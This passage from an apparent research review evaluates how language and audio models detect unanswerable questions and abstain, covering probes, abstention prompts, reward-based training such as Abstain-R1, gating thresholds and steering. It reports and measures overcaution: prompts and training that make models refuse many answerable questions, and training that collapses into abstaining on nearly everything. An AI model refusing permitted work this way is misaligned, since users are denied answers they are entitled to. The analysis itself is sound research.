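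No single measure worked best for all the models Kuan and colleagues tested. P(True), in which a model rates its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.89 for Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, but only 0.52 for the 3-billion version. Even 0.89 was of limited use, because Audio Flamingo 3 answered only 18% of the questions correctly. When the researchers progressively discarded its least certain answers, its accuracy on the rest averaged 40%.

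### Predicting a false answer from hidden states

Nesterenko and colleagues had more success with a probe that reads Qwen2-Audio's hidden states before it replies. They adapted a method for text models from *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026). The probe learns to predict the share of sampled replies that are wrong, so if seven of ten replies to a question are wrong, the target is 0.7.

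The best probe used the last token of the prompt at layer 16 and had an AUROC of 0.773. Probes that averaged the hidden states over the audio tokens did little or no better than chance. The useful signal seems to appear once the model has combined the recording with the question, which fits a failure of judgement. But averaging over up to 30 seconds of audio could hide a signal about one misheard word.

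The result needs a larger test because the model left only 25 of the 235 questions unanswered, which gives the AUROC of 0.773 a wide 95% interval, from 0.671 to 0.863. Nesterenko and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of layer and token position and reported the best, so 0.773 is somewhat optimistic, although several other combinations scored between 0.73 and 0.77. They kept all questions about the same passage together when splitting the data for training and testing. Without this precaution, the AUROC was close to 1, presumably because the probe could recognise the recording.

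The comparison with semantic entropy may also overstate the probe's advantage. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined several kinds of information from the outputs of text models. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting errors by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Combining output information in a similar way might have narrowed the probe's lead on speech.

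Nesterenko and colleagues tested only two systems, both built on Qwen models, using two prompts and English read aloud from written text. They left answerable questions out of the probe's training and test data, so it is unclear whether the probe would also flag questions that the model could answer correctly.

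## Prompts, training and gates that improve detection

Telling Qwen2-Audio that it could abstain prevented most of its false answers in one test of synthesized speech, but the model then refused most of the answerable questions too. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, found a more extreme case in LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. By default, it correctly abstained on 33.2% of unanswerable questions. A prompt encouraging it to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised this to 93.8%, but the share of answerable questions it got right fell from 37.5% to 6.1%.

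A low over-refusal rate can be just as misleading. Liang and colleagues, who developed the training method Abstain-R1, trained one version of a small model without unanswerable problems. That version refused only 0.5% of answerable test questions and was more accurate on them than any other version, but it abstained on 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

A fair comparison needs both rates, and when both differ, the choice depends on the use. A wrong dose of prednisone can harm a dog, while an unnecessary question about its weight takes the owner a few seconds to answer.

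### What an abstention prompt changes

On *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues tried a system prompt that instructs the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing when there is too little evidence for an answer. If a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption, the model should ask the user for clarification. It should pick from a list of options only if the question is well specified.

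The prompt improved recall with little loss of precision in both ordinary and reasoning models, although precision is only an indirect measure of over-refusal. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

A prompt could raise recall without making the model better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, by making it abstain at a lower level of doubt. Suppose a model abstains when its internal doubt score for a question exceeds a threshold, and the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions form two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines how far apart the curves are, and therefore the recall at each over-refusal rate.

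| Over-refusal rate | Recall if AUROC is 0.65 | Recall if AUROC is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 57% |
| 20% | 38% | 83% |
| 57% | 76% | 98% |

A prompt that only makes the model more cautious moves it down a column. Moving to the right-hand column takes a better signal.

When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B, whose premise check had an AUROC of 0.65, to point out false assumptions, its results were close to those in the last row. It challenged 74% of the questions with false presuppositions, but also 57% of the sound questions.

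Changing the threshold is still worthwhile when the signal is good. Hasanov and colleagues report that, on mathematics problems from *AbstentionBench*, an abstention prompt raised the small model Qwen3.5 2B's correct abstention rate from 71.0% to 82.4%. Accuracy on the answerable problems fell only from 71.3% to 67.5%.

### Missing passages and misleading ones

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with different sets of passages. Some sets contained the answer, while others contained five related passages without it. In the misleading sets, one passage supported a wrong answer. For a question about who sang a song, Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with "Anne Archer".

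Models told to abstain if the passages were insufficient answered at most 1% of the questions whose answer was missing. Without that instruction, they still seldom answered, except for Phi-4-mini, which answered 26.7% of these questions on one dataset. The required reply format included a choice between "answer" and "abstain", which may have served as a reminder.

The misleading passages had a very different effect. The table gives the share of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets.

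| Method | Misleading passage | Good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention instruction | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if the passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Even with good passages, 45.8% of the answers that the abstention instruction removed had been correct. About 57% of the models' answers were correct without the instruction, so it was only slightly better at removing wrong answers than random removal would have been.

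However, the 41.6% is not a false-answer rate in the usual sense. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and a passage that names Anne Archer answers the question, although wrongly. The question is therefore answerable by Joren and colleagues' definition, and a model that replies "Anne Archer" has followed its instructions. Setiawan similarly concludes that an abstention prompt makes a model check whether the text is sufficient but not whether it is true.

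Checking the truth takes other evidence, and these models had little. From memory alone, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions that had misleading versions. The last two methods in the table relied on that memory. They blocked most of the misleading answers but also discarded 49.8% and 31.0%, respectively, of the correct answers the models could give from good passages.

### Rewarding the right reason for abstaining

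The experiments on efficient reasoning found that rewarding correct abstention can raise recall in reasoning models. Abstain-R1 also rewards the model for identifying what is missing. In one example, a problem defines *x* by the equation cos(arctan *x*) = *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*, but never defines *y*. A model that says "I don't know" because *x* is hard to calculate has abstained for the wrong reason.

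Liang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 3B. They first trained it to imitate 4,600 worked examples written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Besides a point for using the correct format, replies earned these rewards:

| Reply | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
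| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", gap not correctly identified | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", gap correctly identified | – | 1 |

A separate small model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. Any "I don't know" on an answerable problem loses a point, regardless of the reason given.

These numbers determine how sure a model should be before it abstains. Let *q* be the probability that the problem is unanswerable, and *a* the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − *q*) × *a* on average. Abstaining with the right explanation earns *q* − (1 − *q*), so it is the better choice when

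*q* > (1 + *a*) / (2 + *a*).

If *a* is 0.5, the model should abstain once it estimates a 60% chance that something is missing. If it can't identify the gap, it earns only 0.3 for abstaining correctly, and the threshold rises to 83%. The reward therefore encourages the model to identify the gap as well as detect that there is one. It also favours guessing on hard but answerable problems, because a wrong answer isn't penalised, while abstaining loses a point.

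The table compares several versions on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions drawn mostly from *AbstentionBench*.

| Model | Accuracy, answerable | Over-refusal | Recall | Abstained and identified the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Same model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained on worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
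| Abstain-R1 without the explanation reward | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without the over-refusal penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Recall rose by almost 59 points while over-refusal rose by less than two. But the original model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, which makes it an unusual baseline. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the same gain in recall. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what kind of reply the test scores as correct.

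The reward for explanations had a smaller effect. It added about 5 points to the share of gaps identified and 4 points to recall, but it also raised over-refusal by 3 points. The penalty for refusing answerable questions mattered more. Without it, over-refusal reached 36.2%. Abstain-R1 is competitive with DeepSeek R1 on unanswerable questions, as Liang and colleagues say, but it refused more than twice as many answerable ones.

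### Why training can end in constant abstention

Bottman and Oblomkov had found that a single reward for "I don't know" could push a model towards abstaining on nearly everything. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain how this can happen. They give 1 point for success, *c* points for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and nothing for an error. The average reward for a task is then

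*p*(success) + *c* × *p*(fallback).

This puts the three outcomes in the right order, but training almost stops once nearly all of the model's replies are fallbacks. Reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing its replies, and by then there are hardly any successes to learn from. In one maze task, two standard methods always ended up choosing the fallback when *c* was 0.4.

Arora and colleagues maximise a different quantity:

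(1 − *c*) × log *p*(success) + *c* × log(1 − *p*(error)).

The logarithms make an increase in successes count for more when successes are rare. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the model replaces some fallbacks with successes, leaving its error rate unchanged. The average reward rises by 0.006 whether the success rate goes from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%. The new quantity rises by 0.42 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so training strongly discourages the model from abandoning the task altogether.

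A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with this method on mathematics problems at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction. On AIME, a difficult school competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

The model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems at that setting. Every AIME problem has an answer, so all of those abstentions count as over-refusals by the usual definition, although nearly all replaced wrong answers. A low over-refusal rate is a sensible goal only if the model can answer the questions it accepts. These results also concern problems that were too hard for the model, not problems with missing information.

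### When compression removes the evidence

Information can disappear after a model has received it. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache. Some systems save memory by deleting the entries that seem least important, but these may include the answer. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a model asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The founder was Mike Medavoy, but after this compression removed his name, the model answered "Kevin Smith".

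To create training data, they located the short phrases needed for each answer and measured how much of each survived:

survival = tokens of the phrase that remain / tokens in the phrase.

The model had to answer if at least 80% of every phrase survived and refuse if less than 30% of any phrase survived. Cases in between were excluded. About 2,600 examples were enough to train a small add-on for Qwen2.5 7B that reduced false answers on 366 unanswerable cases from 232 to 7.

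The training had a clear advantage over a prompt in avoiding over-refusal. When 80% of the tokens remained, an abstention prompt made the original model refuse about half of the answerable cases, while an add-on trained on several compression methods refused 6% to 10% of them. When half of the tokens remained, answerable and unanswerable cases were more evenly mixed, and the difference between the prompt and the training was too small to be conclusive.

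The overall score is less informative, because a simple rule based only on how much text remained, refusing below 80%, was right 93% of the time, compared with 86% for the trained model. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari therefore also kept the amount of text constant and changed which half remained. The model answered when it had the more important half and abstained when it didn't, so it was not relying on length alone.

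These tests deleted tokens and gave the model the remaining text as an ordinary prompt. When the cache itself was compressed, the original model correctly answered 4 of the 97 cases counted as answerable because the evidence had survived, and the best of the trained versions correctly answered 24.

### Teaching audio models about absent sounds

Audio models need similar examples, because descriptions of recordings usually cover what is audible and rarely what isn't. In *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear* (2025), Kuan and Lee used a language model to write training examples about sounds missing from a recording. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter that passes audio to it. The combined model reported fewer sounds that weren't there and kept its performance on ordinary audio questions.

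*Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* (2025) compares training a model to say "I don't know" with prompting it to reason about the recording first. Both methods made models more reliable, to different degrees. But a model that has learned to say when a recording contains no dog may not detect that a burst of noise has covered the word "Boston". The masked-word tests by Huang and colleagues would be a better check of whether a model can detect missing speech.

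### Two thresholds instead of one

A gate leaves the model as it is and decides whether to release its answer. The circuit-based policy described earlier is one example. Wagner built another from his finding that confidence and answerability are nearly separate. His gate releases an answer only if the answerability score and the confidence score both exceed their thresholds, and it has a separate limit for each kind of error:

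- The model may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions.
- It may release at most 50% of the answers that would be wrong.

Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data and then fixed them. He then calculated upper confidence bounds for both error rates on a second part, and the policy passed only if each bound was within its limit. This is a strict test with so little data. One model answered only one of 28 unanswerable questions (3.6%), but the upper bound was 16%, just over the limit.

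For Llama 3.1 8B, the two-threshold policy passed and kept 12 (75%) of the correct answers in a third part of the data, which contained only 16. A confidence threshold alone also passed but kept only 5 (31%), because it had to be very high to exclude unanswerable questions. A learned combination of the two scores kept 13, but it doesn't show which score caused the gate to block an answer.

The two-threshold policy passed for only two of the five models. Wagner writes that no other policy passed for the largest, Qwen2.5 14B, but in his full results a threshold on answerability alone also passed, keeping 35% of the correct answers, compared with 47% for the two-threshold policy. When he repeated the whole procedure on 100 random divisions of the data, it produced a passing policy 68 times for Llama and 18 times for Gemma 2 2B.

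The 50% limit on wrong answers is generous. Llama got 42% of answerable questions right. Out of 100 such questions, the gate would release about 32 correct answers and could release up to 29 wrong ones. Wagner could not meet a stricter limit for any model, partly because he had few wrong answers to test on.

### Checking premises only when a probe raises doubt

Wagner's other gate selects the prompt. Only questions that a probe marks as doubtful come with the instruction to point out false assumptions. He set the probe to select 35% of the questions from CREPE, the Reddit collection, and also selected 35% at random for comparison.

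| Llama 3.1 8B | False presuppositions challenged | Sound questions challenged | Share of challenges that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction on every question | 74% | 57% | 56% |
| Instruction on a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 57% |
| Instruction where the probe raises doubt | 42% | 14% | 75% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because the test had equal numbers of each kind of question. The paper says the probe roughly triples the precision of challenges, but its figures show a rise from 56% to 75%. For Qwen2.5 7B, precision rose from 49% to 72%.

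With the forum's real mix of questions, about 30% of the challenges would be justified if every question got the instruction, and about 50% with the probe as a gate. The gate saves many users from a pointless correction, but it misses 58% of false presuppositions, compared with 26% when every question gets the instruction.

On CREPE, a gate that refuses doubtful questions also refuses many sound ones. When Wagner required that the models answer no more than 15% of the questions with false presuppositions, four of the five met that limit. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model then answered only 9% of the sound questions, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models answered 23% to 25%. The signal on CREPE is too weak for any choice of threshold to fix this.

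### Asking for the missing fact

Declining to name a dose protects the dog, but its owner gets the right one only if the model asks for the weight.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested this skill in *QuestBench*, a set of logic, planning and arithmetic problems that each lack one necessary fact. The model has to choose the question that would make the problem solvable. The best models then available did well on arithmetic but chose correctly only about 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. They sometimes failed to identify the missing fact in problems they could solve when complete. Because the task is always to choose a question, *QuestBench* doesn't measure whether a model would notice the gap unprompted.

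Liang and colleagues' results suggest that some models don't explain what information is missing because nobody has asked them to. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 47.2% of the unanswerable questions but correctly identified the missing information in only about 5% of those abstentions. With a few examples in the prompt, it abstained about as often but identified the missing information in 80% of cases. DeepSeek R1 had more trouble deciding to abstain than identifying what was missing. Without examples, it abstained on only about half of the questions but identified the missing information in 89% of those cases.

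### How far the remedies transfer

Abstain-R1 improved less on tests unlike its training data. Recall rose by 59 points on Abstain-Test, which draws on the same datasets as the worked examples used in training. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test not used in training, recall rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and over-refusal from 15.3% to 16.8%. On SelfAware, recall rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but that test included only unanswerable questions, so abstaining more often on all questions could alone explain the gain.

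The model that learned caution from hard mathematics also abstained more on *AbstentionBench*. Arora and colleagues report that its F1 score for abstention rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest, compared with 0.59 for a standard Qwen3 model of the same size. This is weak evidence that the model learned to recognise missing information, because a model that always abstains would score 0.67 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable.

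Variety in the training data helps. When Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari trained on one compression method, accuracy rose by 53 points on that method but only about 20 on a method that deleted different tokens. Training on three methods raised the gain on that second method to between 43 and 53 points, depending on the version. In audio, *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* found that reliability learned on one type of audio (speech, music or other sounds) carried over to the others, despite the large differences between them.

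How well steering works also depends on what kind of information is missing. Hasanov and colleagues identified internal features that were more active when LLaVA correctly abstained and others that were more active when it correctly answered. They then strengthened the abstention features and weakened the answering features. They tested this on pairs of questions, one answerable and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if the model handled both questions correctly.

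| Why the question has no valid answer | No change | Abstention prompt | Steering | Best confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| Options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |

A different method was best in each row. Steering worked best when the question and image didn't match, even though the examples used to find the features also included ones with missing options.

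On mathematics, the same approach raised Qwen3.5 2B's correct abstention from 71.0% to 88.2% and lowered its accuracy on answerable problems by only about 2 points. It brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue's multi-fact questions. Hasanov and colleagues think this is because their method changes the hidden states while the model reads the prompt, but on MuSiQue the gap in the information may become apparent only when the model later tries to combine the facts.
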